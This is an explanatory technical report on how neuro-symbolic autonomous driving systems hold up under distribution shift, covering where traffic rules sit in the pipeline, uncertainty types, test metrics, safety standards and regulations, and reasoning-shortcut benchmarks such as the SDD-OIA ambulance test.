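# Robustness of neuro-symbolic driving systems in unfamiliar and uncertain urban conditions

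## How neuro-symbolic driving systems work and what counts as a shift

A neuro-symbolic driving system, or hybrid system, combines trained neural networks with explicit rules. The networks turn camera images and other sensor data into a description of the scene, and in many systems they also plan the car's path. The rules express traffic law ("stop at a red light") or physics ("at this speed the car needs this much road to stop") in a form that a person can read and a computer can apply.

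Purely learned driving systems copy patterns in their training data. They do well in scenes that resemble this data, which engineers call in-distribution. They can fail in out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, scenes, which differ from the data in some identifiable way, such as a new object, a new street or a changed law. The difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called a distribution shift. Builders of hybrid systems often hope that rules will keep the car safe across such a shift. Whether this hope is reasonable depends on where the rules are placed in the system and what information they receive.

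### One scene, from image to brake

A car approaches a signal-controlled crossing at 50 km/h. The light is red and a pedestrian stands at the kerb. The car's camera produces a grid of unlabelled pixels, which a neural network converts into a few named facts, called concepts: a red light ahead, a stop line 20 metres away, and a pedestrian on the right about to cross. The system's rules take only these concepts as input.

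*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) bases its red-light rule on stopping distance. A car that brakes at a constant rate a, with distance d left, can stop in time only if its speed is at most v = √(2ad). With 20 metres left and braking of 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 12.6 m/s, or 46 km/h, so a car travelling at 50 km/h is slightly too fast. The system writes the pedal command as a number between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle), and the rule caps that number at the safe speed minus the actual speed, divided by a scaling constant. If the constant is 5 m/s, the cap is about −0.25. If the network outputs gentle throttle, say 0.3, the rule replaces it with a quarter of full braking.

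If the network puts the stop line at 30 metres when it is really at 20, the calculated safe speed rises to 15.5 m/s, the cap becomes 0.32, and the throttle command of 0.3 passes unchanged. The car then accelerates towards a red light, even though the rule and the arithmetic are correct.

### Four places where rules can sit

*Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) surveys how engineers put traffic knowledge into driving software. Most of the neuro-symbolic designs apply the rules during training, in a reasoner that works on the predicted concepts, in the planner, or in a final check before the vehicle executes a command.

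Rules used in training shape the network but are not applied afterwards. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that maps images and text to steering and throttle, using three checks encoded from the UK Highway Code. One, the priority rule, requires the car to slow for a pedestrian at a light-controlled crossing when the car's signal is red. For each training image, they drew four candidate actions, projected each a short way ahead with a simple motion model, and scored every applicable rule +1 if the action satisfied it and −1 if it did not. The reward was the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for rules satisfied, minus the squared distance from the expert driver's action. Before this stage, the model never slowed when the priority rule required it, but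 after training with the best of three methods, it always did on the held-out images.

That result depends on a second neural network, a frozen vision-language model that supplied the facts about the scene for both the reward and the final scoring. Where this model overlooks a pedestrian, the priority rule counts as inactive, so the driving model learns nothing about yielding from that image and the score misses any failure to yield. After training, compliance depends only on the driving model's weights, and whether it carries over to an unfamiliar crossing is as uncertain as for any other learned behaviour. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) instead trains a network on the execution traces of a rule-based planner, so that its stated reasons and its trajectory come from one computation. When the system drives, it is still a network imitating the planner.

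A reasoner over predicted concepts runs while the car is driving. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026), perception produces a logical fact for each object, giving its category, distance, speed, heading and time to collision. A large language model uses these facts to suggest three to six rules for the scene. A logic solver then resolves conflicts in a fixed order of priority: emergency avoidance, then precaution, then legal compliance and efficiency. It outputs one decision, such as "yield, target speed zero".

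Although this system is described as deductive, several parts of it are learned. The language model writes some of the rules, so they can be wrong in ways that a fixed rule book cannot. The solver's decision is then converted into a learned vector, which changes the planning network's internal query and the starting speed of a motion model, and a network adds corrections to the resulting path. With these learned steps in between, the car is not guaranteed to stop when the solver chooses zero. The rules can also be out of date, because in simulated driving the language model refreshed them every 1.5 seconds, while the solver ran ten times a second. At 50 km/h a car travels 21 metres between refreshes.

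Planners can use rules to generate trajectories or to choose among them. Some treat the rules as hard constraints in an optimisation problem, but Manas and Paschke note that the worst-case planning time of formal-logic methods grows exponentially with the size of the rule set. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) applies rules more softly, by having a rule-based planner and a network score the same candidate trajectories. The rule-based planner ranks the candidates by seven rules in order of importance, with collision avoidance first and traffic lights third. It then converts the ranking into "pseudo-counts", which are equivalent to having observed a fixed number of drives. The network estimates how many relevant examples the training data contain for each candidate, and the system adds the two sets of counts.

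In an invented example, the rules contribute 100 counts, 90 for stopping and 10 for driving on. In a familiar scene, the network might add 200 for stopping and 700 for driving on, so driving on wins by 710 to 290. In an unfamiliar scene, the network should have little evidence and add perhaps 2 and 8, so stopping wins by 92 to 18. But if the network assigns high evidence to a scene unlike anything in its training data, its counts outweigh those from the rules when the rules matter most. The rule-based planner also needs to know where the other road users are. Patrikar and colleagues gave both planners position histories and a map, so their experiments did not test the step from camera image to concept.

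In the red-light example, the rules act as a final check on commands. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues add such a check, which they call a safety guard, to an already trained driving network called TransFuser v6. The guard takes the object detections, overhead map of the scene and planned path that the network already computes, and uses them to convert five rules into limits on pedals and steering. It replaces any command that breaks a limit with the nearest one that does not. The network still supplies the plan and almost all the facts, so a guard of this kind can slow the car but cannot find a way round an obstacle if the planner has not proposed one.

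### Why rules might carry over, and why they might not

Rules are useful in unfamiliar scenes because they cover cases that the people who wrote them never imagined. A car needs the same distance to stop for a pedestrian, a deer or a fallen refrigerator, so a rule that refers only to distance and speed holds whatever the object looks like. A learned driving system has to infer this from examples, and Gilpin and Ilievski argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain* that nobody can realistically gather enough data for every rare situation.

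A rule takes effect only if the system judges its conditions to be true. Gilpin and Ilievski recount the fatal crash of an Uber test car, in which the laser scanner (lidar) detected the pedestrian but the software dismissed the detection as a false alarm. Even a perfect rule about yielding to pedestrians would not have helped, because the software would not have told it that a pedestrian was there. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) found a milder version of this problem in simulation when they replaced pedestrians with animals. The detectors of two learned driving models coped better with upright, long-legged animals such as deer and zebras, and often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. A yielding rule that relied on those detectors would tend to protect deer but miss pigs.

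Some designs reduce this dependence. The guard designed by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues has a radar channel that brakes for any solid object on the planned path, whatever its class. This helps enforce a rule against collisions, but it doesn't work for a red light, which has no radar signature, or for a pedestrian who is still on the pavement.

Rules can also be wrong about the world when perception is right. *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (2023) gives the example of software that strictly assumes other drivers obey the law, and so mispredicts the path of any driver who breaks it. A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a concept such as "red light" and still give the right answers on all its training data, an error that researchers call a reasoning shortcut. The argument for rules therefore gives no reason to expect that a system will still identify concepts correctly from pixels after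 a shift, because it covers only the step from concept to command.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network can be unsure about the pedestrian at the crossing for two quite different reasons.

Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the sensor data lack information the system needs. A parked van may hide half the pavement, low sun may wash out the traffic signal, or rain may add noise to the image. More training would not settle whether someone is standing behind the van, because the image does not contain that information. The vehicle needs a better view, which it can get by using a second sensor, approaching more slowly or waiting a moment.

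A network may also be uncertain because it lacks relevant training data. Any human driver would immediately recognize someone crossing in full daylight in a dinosaur costume as a person, but the network may not, because its training data contained nothing similar. Patrikar and colleagues define this epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty in predictions that stems from limited data. More examples of the right kind would reduce it.

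Epistemic uncertainty is harder to notice. A network's ordinary confidence score mainly measures how clearly one known class beats the others, so an object that belongs to none of them can still get a high score. Engineers therefore add separate measures, such as the disagreement between several independently trained networks. Patrikar and colleagues fix the total amount of evidence at the size of the training set and make the network distribute it over all possible inputs. Giving more evidence to one region means giving less to another, so scenes far from the training data should receive little. The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. Doubt about what is behind the van is a reason for caution under the existing rules, whereas a lack of training data is a reason to distrust the concepts that the rules take as input, including the confident ones.

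### Five kinds of shift

A claim that a system is "robust to distribution shift" is incomplete unless it specifies the shift. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) splits driving conditions into two types of scene, four seasons, three kinds of weather, and day or night, which makes 48 combinations before counting any differences in road users. For urban driving, it helps to separate five kinds of shift.

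In an appearance shift, familiar things look different, such as when snow or stickers cover part of a stop sign or a pedestrian carries a large umbrella. The correct action stays the same, but the objects are harder for the perception system to recognize.

A layout shift changes how the road and the objects on it are arranged. A car may be parked at an odd angle, roadworks may lack their usual warning sign, or a junction may have a shape that the training city did not have. Even small changes can cause failures. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested TransFuser++, a learned driving model that uses camera and lidar, on roadworks in the CARLA simulator. It sometimes got past the standard version, but never did so cleanly when the main warning sign was removed, even though the obstacle was still in plain view. *ControlledShifts* (2026) takes a related approach to models that predict road users'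 paths, withholding whole types of road layout from training.

The behaviour of other road users can shift even when every object looks ordinary. For example, pedestrians may walk along the lane instead of across it, or a normal car may take the right of way when only emergency vehicles did so in training. In *Fail2Drive*, the right-of-way change noticeably increased the collisions of two learned drivers. That benchmark uses "behavioral" for unusual actions that the tested car itself must perform, such as waiting at a fully blocked road.

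A car can drift into unfamiliar states even when its surroundings stay the same. For example, it may come out of a right turn 40 centimetres too wide and face the kerb at an angle that was absent from the expert demonstrations. Its next action is then a little worse, and the one after that worse again. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) describes how each steering error changes the vehicle's next state, until the car reaches states that are rare or absent in the training data. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, gives the standard worst-case bound. If a learned driver errs at rate ε on the expert's states, its extra cost over T decisions can grow as fast as T²ε. At 20 decisions a second, one minute contains 1,200 decisions, and doubling the length of the drive can quadruple the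 extra cost. Kieto's small network nevertheless drove for hours without a collision, but there was no other traffic, and the result is Kieto's observation rather than a controlled measurement.

Finally, the traffic rules can change. A car trained in a city that allows right turns on red may move to one that forbids them, where its old behaviour is illegal even though the images look the same. Hybrid systems have their clearest advantage here because an engineer can edit an explicit rule in minutes, and Manas and Paschke describe systems that use a language model to read local driver handbooks. An edit takes effect at once if the rule is part of a final check or reasoner, but if the rule was used only during training, the system must be retrained.

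*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts more generally, by which part of the interaction changed: the starting situation, the observation, the way the system carries out its policy, the response of the world, or the reward. Appearance shifts belong mostly to the observation, changes in the behaviour of others to the response of the world, and changed rules to the reward. The scheme leaves out drift because Wibowo and colleagues treat it as an effect of learning from limited data and use the word "source" only for something that has actually changed. In their experiments, which used small grid worlds rather than cars, no single learning method did best under every shift, so a test under one kind of shift is weak evidence about the other four.

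### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and scores

In an open-loop test, the system plans a path from recorded data, and the tester compares that path with what the human driver did. The plan has no effect on the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. Only a closed-loop test can expose drift. Braking half a second late at the red light adds a modest distance error in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test it can put the car on the crossing with the pedestrian.

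*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists further reasons why the results disagree. Open-loop scores often penalise a sensible path that differs from the recorded one, and the tests usually don't include reactions from other road users. Closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and the simulator. The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of the same system, such as Wei and AbdAlmageed's. On recorded data, its planned path was on average 0.49 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.60 metres for the learned system it builds on. In closed loop, it successfully completed 22% of the 220 routes in the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive, compared with 18% for the learned system.

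Better open-loop metrics match closed-loop results more closely. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that also counts safety and progress, with closed-loop driving scores on Bench2Drive. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the comparison covered only eight methods, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1, and some methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks.

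Closed-loop benchmarks in CARLA mostly report a driving score (DS) and a success rate (SR). The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car covered, reduced by a penalty for each infraction and averaged over routes. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completed without a failure that the benchmark counts. If running a red light multiplies the score by 0.7, a car that finishes its route but runs one red light has a driving score of 70 and a success of zero for that route. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two metrics in their harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which stays close to the lower of the two, so a system with a good driving score but a poor success rate still gets a low combined score.

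Their benchmark pairs 100 familiar routes with 100 unfamiliar ones at the same places, changing only the feature under test. The loss from the familiar to the unfamiliar routes is the generalization gap. TransFuser++ had a driving score of 83.3 and a success rate of 78.5% on the familiar routes:

2 × 83.3 × 78.5 / (83.3 + 78.5) = 80.8

On the unfamiliar routes, the car had a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1%, which give a harmonic mean of 67.5. This is 13.3 points, or 16.5%, below the familiar score. The driving score alone fell by 9.5% and the success rate by 22.2%, so a reported gap means little unless the paper specifies which score it uses and whether the gap is in points or per cent.

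The percentage drop also means little without the starting score. TCP, a simple driver with a single front camera, lost only 9.1% on the same benchmark, with its harmonic mean falling from 30.3 to 27.5. TransFuser++ had a larger percentage drop but still scored more than twice as high as TCP on the unfamiliar routes.

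## Stating a robustness claim and choosing the evidence for it

No test result could disprove a company's claim that its neuro-symbolic system "is robust in urban driving." If the car hit someone in fog, the company could reply that it didn't mean fog, or that "robust" didn't mean perfect. To make the claim testable, the company has to name the system version, the operational design domain, the shift, the measure, the baseline, the threshold and the confidence.

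### From slogan to testable claim

The company first specifies the system as version 3.2, with fixed network weights, rules and detection settings. Changing any of these produces a different system, and the old test results may not apply to it. For example, if an engineer lowers the confidence at which the network reports a pedestrian from 0.5 to 0.3, the yielding rule will take effect more often, even though the rule itself is unchanged. In a design like Wei and AbdAlmageed's, where a language model writes rules during the drive, the version must also include that model and its instructions.

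The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the company intends the car to drive. Here it is city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight, in dry or rainy weather. The company chooses this domain, and it rarely matches the range of conditions the training data actually covers. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume is inside the domain even if no training image contains one. Snow is outside it, so in snow the car should recognize that it has left its domain and stop somewhere safe, an ability that needs a separate claim and test.

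For the shift, the company picks pedestrians who are wearing or carrying things that do not appear in the training data, such as costumes or large boxes. It has to search the data to confirm this. If the perception network started as a general model trained on images from the web, the company may not know what those images contained.

The measure is the share of encounters at signal-controlled crossings in which the car fails to yield to a pedestrian who has the right of way. The company also records how many routes the car completes, because a car can avoid failing to yield by not driving.

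The company needs a baseline to interpret the result. Matched encounters with ordinarily dressed pedestrians would show how much harder the costumes make the task. To support the slogan's claim that the neuro-symbolic design makes the car robust, the company also needs to compare the car with the same car without its rules.

The threshold is the value beyond which the claim is false. The company allows at most 2 failures per 100 encounters, and at most half the failure rate of the car without rules. It writes down both limits before testing, because anyone who sets a limit afterwards can pick one the car has already met.

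Finally, the company requires 95% confidence. In 200 independent encounters, zero failures would establish the 2% limit and nine would refute it, but three would leave the matter open, even though 3 in 200 is only 1.5%. The slogan has become:

> When version 3.2 encounters pedestrians at signal-controlled crossings, and their clothing or what they carry is absent from its training data, it fails to yield in at most 2% of encounters. It fails at most half as often as the same version without its rules, and completes at least 95% as many routes as that version does. These claims apply in daylight, on dry or rainy city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, and each holds with 95% confidence.

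This claim is much narrower than the slogan and does not cover cyclists, night driving or fallen refrigerators. It also depends on how the company selects the 200 encounters. In *Fail2Drive*, a test with only deer and zebras would have made the detectors look far better than a test with only pigs and crocodiles. The company should publish its selection procedure with the claim and ideally have someone else choose the costumes.

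### Why a guarantee from rules is conditional

Builders of hybrid systems can sometimes prove mathematically that, for example, a safety guard never passes a command that breaks its stopping rule. The proof applies only to the facts the guard receives. To protect a pedestrian on a real street, the car must also perceive the pedestrian in time, have a rule that covers the situation, and still have a safe action available.

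Whether a detection comes "in time" depends on the road. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road, braking hard at 8 m/s², and about 19 metres on a wet road where the tyres manage only 5 m/s². If the network detects a pedestrian 15 metres away and the brakes act immediately, the car can stop in time only on the dry road.

Coverage fails when the rule book has no rule for a situation or has one that requires the wrong action. For example, a rule about pedestrians at crossings does not apply to someone walking along the lane, and a red-light rule wrongly keeps the car stopped when a police officer is waving traffic through.

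Sometimes the car detects the hazard and the right rule applies, but no safe action is left. This can happen, for example, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van five metres ahead while a cyclist rides alongside. The system's design can also limit the options, since a safety guard cannot plan a new path.

An illustrative calculation shows how these conditions combine. Say that the car perceives 98% of hazards in time, the rules cover 95% of them, and a safe action is available for 97%. If the three are independent, the share of hazards for which all three hold is

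0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90

The rules miss about one hazard in ten, even though each condition holds at least 95% of the time. A missed hazard does not necessarily lead to a crash, because the network may brake without the rules or the pedestrian may step back.

The three conditions are often not independent, because one cause can undermine more than one of them. Heavy rain hides pedestrians from the camera and lengthens braking distance. An object strange enough to confuse the network may also be one that the people who wrote the rules never considered.

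In the same example, suppose a tenth of hazards occur in heavy rain. In rain, the car perceives 89% of hazards in time and has a safe action for 79%, while in dry weather both figures are 99%. The rules cover 95% in any weather. The averages are still 98% for perception, 95% for rule coverage and 97% for safe actions, and the overall figure is still about 90%. But the rules now protect against 93% of hazards in dry weather and only 67% in rain. If the company moves the unchanged car to a city where half of the hazards occur in rain, the overall figure falls to 80%.

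Dependence between failures does not necessarily make the original average worse. With these three averages, the overall figure must lie between 90%, if the failures never coincide, and 95%, if they coincide as much as possible. But the average is a poor guide to a place with a different mix of driving conditions. A tester should therefore measure all three conditions in the same encounters and report the results separately for each kind of weather or shift. Multiplying component scores from unrelated tests hides the cases that a robustness claim is about.

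### Matching the evidence to the claim

Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. The table lists the least that would support it.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | What this evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts are accurate | Error rates for each concept on labelled familiar and shifted scenes, with missed hazards separate from false alarms | Whether the car acts correctly on the concepts |
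| The confidence is calibrated | Stated confidence against actual accuracy, separately for familiar and shifted scenes | Whether a particular detection is right, or whether the car responds sensibly to doubt |
| The car complies with the rules | Logs of the car's actions, checked against facts from a source other than the car's own perception | Whether the rules cover every hazard, or whether obeying them is safe |
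| The car is safe in closed loop | Repeated drives on matched familiar and shifted routes, among traffic that reacts, with collisions and progress both reported | Whether real sensors, streets and people behave like the simulated ones |
| The rules cause the improvement | An ablation: the same system on the same routes, with and without the rules | Whether the rules would help another network or under another shift |
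| The car is safe on the road | Crashes and distance driven within the stated domain, compared with human drivers in similar conditions | Why the car is safe, or how it will perform in another city or after an update |

A car that never detects a pedestrian will appear in its own logs to have obeyed every rule about pedestrians, so an independent source of facts matters. In a simulator, the tester can use the true positions of all objects. Dagda and colleagues' compliance figures lack this independence because the model that scored the car's actions had also guided its training.

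Evidence from the road is similarly weak when it omits the distance driven. In comments to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Consumer Reports (2026) argued that crash counts alone cannot support an informed evaluation. Ten crashes in a hundred thousand kilometres is a thousand times the crash rate of ten in a hundred million. The organization also wants crash reports to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a relevant system had failed and whether a remote operator was helping.

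In an ablation, the tester removes one part of a system and measures what changes. This is simple for a safety guard, because the tester can let every command through unaltered. If the rules shaped the training, the builder has to train a second network without them, on the same data and for the same time. The builder should also repeat both trainings from several random starting points, because the starting point alone can make two networks differ.

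The comparison must change only the rules. Wei and AbdAlmageed's hybrid system completed more simulated routes than the learned system it builds on, but it also has additional learned parts, so that comparison alone is not enough to attribute the gain to the logic. A guard may prevent collisions merely by slowing the car. Testers can check this by adding a control car that has no rules but drives at the same reduced average speed.

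One more run, in which the simulator gives the rules the true concepts, separates perception failures from rule failures. In an invented example, the car fails to yield in 12% of encounters without rules, in 9% with rules, and in 3% when the rules receive true concepts. The rules prevent a quarter of the failures as built and would prevent three quarters with perfect perception, so the company has more to gain from better detection than from more rules. In the remaining 3% of encounters, no rule covers the case, the rules act too late, or no safe action is left.

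### What the standards require

A manufacturer has to fit individual claims like these into a larger argument that the car is safe. Several standards describe how to build this argument.

A car can miss a pedestrian in a costume even when its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of hazard, which is outside the scope of ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. ISO 21448 addresses unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or parts of the system that perform inadequately. A hybrid system can have both problems, because a missing rule is a gap in the specification and a missed pedestrian is a failure of performance. The standard gives guidance on design, testing and operation for systems ranging from driver assistance to full automation.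 The 2022 edition is current, but ISO began to study a working draft of its replacement in July 2026.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both of these standards to AI. It has no universal pass mark. According to its introduction, the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so each manufacturer must build an assurance argument for its own project. The guidance applies both when AI performs the driving function and when it serves as a safety mechanism, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by describing a network as part of the safety guard.

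This document covers topics relevant to a robustness claim. ISO's August 2024 draft has annex sections on out-of-distribution data, distributional shift and the calibration of confidence. It also includes an example argument with "assurance claim points", which add support for an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. In the crossing example, one such point would be the step from simulated costumes to real ones, where the company has to explain why success with simulated costumes is evidence about real ones. ISO published the document in December 2024 and has already marked it for revision. In October 2026, ISO registered a project for the first part, on definitions and concepts, of a new ISO 8800 series.

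The UL 4600 standard covers the whole safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. For the crossing, the main claim might be that the car yields safely throughout its domain. Separate claims about timely perception, the coverage of the rules and the availability of a safe action would support it, each with its own test results. If the car fails in heavy rain, a reviewer can trace which claim was wrong and what else relied on it.

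The current third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and UL expects design teams to add items to its lists. A manufacturer could therefore address every listed item and still have an inadequate safety case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 as complements to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which are insufficient by themselves for cars that take over the driving.

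### What the UN and EU rules require

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, use credible test environments, demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk and monitor it after release. Testing must combine simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), an online record of the negotiations.

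The rules consist of two legal texts. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the underlying agreement, including the United States, must start its own process for adopting some or all of it. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a different agreement, under which countries recognize one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of this regulation on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

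The drafts of both texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in the forum's session records on GlobalAutoRegs. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, likewise describes an approach based on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics.

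The closest thing to a general threshold is that the system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* identifies as a central principle. Consumer Reports supports the comparison but considers it insufficient without objective criteria. Two manufacturers could imagine different careful drivers and judge the same car differently. A British proposal of May 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies this level of safety. It would allow different methods, such as modelling a reference driver or specifying good behaviour. The guidance was still under revision in September. GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2029 as the date by which the forum expects final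 drafts of further amendments to both regulations.

The manufacturer thus still makes most of the choices in the crossing example, including the shift, the measure and the numerical limit, and the quality of the result depends on who checks them. Consumer Reports notes that in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly steps in after they are on the road. It warns that without independent review, a safety case could become a mere "documentation exercise".

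Regulation 2018/858 incorporates UN regulations of the same kind as No. 185 into the EU's vehicle approval system (European Commission, 2025). The EU also has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. As adopted in 2022, these rules require a safety management system, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety evidence, and tests. They also include an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation for comparable transport services. The UN's human-driver standard has no such figure.

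None of these standards and rules treats hybrid systems as a separate category in its published scope or official summary. ISO/PAS 8800 allows any AI method but concentrates on machine learning. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European car-parts suppliers' association, calls the UN framework "strictly technology-neutral", and Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) describes it similarly. A manufacturer therefore gets no automatic credit for using symbolic rules. Such rules can still make part of the safety case easier to write, because an engineer can compare a stopping rule with the traffic law line by line, which is impossible with millions of network weights. But this comparison assumes that what the network classifies as a "red light" or "pedestrian" matches what the law means by those terms, which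 the manufacturer has to test separately.

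## Testing whether the learned concepts mean what the rules assume

Researchers often train neuro-symbolic models on images labelled only with the correct action, such as "stop" or "go". The labels don't identify which images contain a red light or a pedestrian, so the network has to learn these concepts by itself. The only check on them is whether the rules then produce the right action.

Suppose the rules require the car to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network could classify every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, and the car would still stop in every training image where it should. More images of the same kind would not correct this swap, known as a reasoning shortcut, because the car's decisions on them would already be correct. Testing those decisions on new images from the same city would not reveal it either.

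*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with an autonomous ambulance. An engineer reuses the trained network and adds a rule that the ambulance may cross on red in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the network reports a red light, and the ambulance drives on. If the network also reports red lights as pedestrians, the ambulance would stop at a red light even when the crossing is empty. The new rule is correct and the software applies it correctly, but the network's "red light" output does not reliably indicate a red light.

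### When the rules leave room for a shortcut

Write g for the true concepts in a scene and α(g) for the concepts that the network reports. The rules, β, turn concepts into an action. The network gets every training answer right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Correct perception, where α(g) = g, always satisfies this condition. Every other α that satisfies it is a reasoning shortcut, so a shortcut is possible whenever more than one assignment of concepts fits both the rules and the labels. Marconato and colleagues proved that counting these assignments gives the number of equally good solutions, provided that each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine a single action. The first assumption fails when a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van.

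Even a small set of rules can allow many shortcuts. Take two concepts, red light and pedestrian, and a rule to stop if either is present. If the training images show all four combinations, an empty road must map to "neither", the only output that lets the car go. Each of the other three scenes can map to any of the three outputs that make the car stop. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments that fit every label, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

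Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, published a benchmark, rsbench, that includes countrss, a program that counts a task's possible reasoning shortcuts before anyone trains a network. They demonstrated countrss on images of three handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The answer to the AND task is "true" if all three digits are 1, and the answer to the XOR task is "true" if an odd number of them are.

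| Training data | Solutions for AND | Solutions for XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example | 48 if the answer is "true", 336 if "false" | 192 |

These figures match a simple model of what the network can do, which is narrower than the one behind the 27 above. The network can match the three digits to the three concepts in 6 orders, and it can read each digit correctly, invert it, always report 0 or always report 1. That makes 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates. A single XOR example eliminates half of them. All eight AND examples together leave only the 6 candidates that read every digit correctly, one for each order. Bortolotti and colleagues call all six shortcuts, but only five are, because one is the intended order.

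A rule to stop for any of three hazards has the same structure as AND, with "no hazard" in place of "all ones". Even if the training set contains every combination of hazards, six ways to match the hazards to their names remain possible, including one that swaps pedestrian and red light. A "go" image is much more informative than a "stop" image because it shows that all three hazards are absent. It leaves 48 candidates, while a "stop" image leaves 336.

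### Two driving datasets

Most of the evidence about driving comes from two datasets. One of them, BDD-OIA, has about 23,000 real dashcam frames. For each frame, annotators marked which of four actions (forward, stop, left and right) were appropriate and which of 21 yes-or-no concepts applied. Under the rules, a green light, traffic to follow or a clear road permits driving forward. A red light, a stop sign or an obstacle requires stopping, and stopping excludes driving forward. Some rules link concepts, so a light cannot be both red and green, and the road is clear only if it has no obstacle.

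Testing a shift with BDD-OIA is hard because its footage is real, so testers cannot choose which combinations of concepts appear. Bortolotti and colleagues built a synthetic counterpart, SDD-OIA, with the same actions, concepts and default rules. Its generator picks the actions, then concepts that lead to them, and then renders a three-dimensional street scene. Testers can withhold some combinations of concepts from training or change a rule.

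Both datasets allow only open-loop tests on single still images, without speeds or stopping distances, so researchers can use them to test what the learned concepts mean but not whether a car drives safely.

### The ambulance test of 2024

Bortolotti and colleagues used SDD-OIA to run the ambulance test on five models, training them under the ordinary rules and scoring them under the emergency rules.

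Two of the models, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, are hybrids. DeepProbLog uses exact logic to calculate the probability of each action from the probabilities of the concepts. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to reward predictions that agree with the rules during training. The concept-bottleneck model also predicts concepts, but uses a learned layer to turn them into actions. The plain network predicts actions directly from the image. The last model does so from the image features of CLIP, a network OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web.

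The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported items that are correct with the share of true items that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, ambulance rules | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Concept-bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
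| Plain network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

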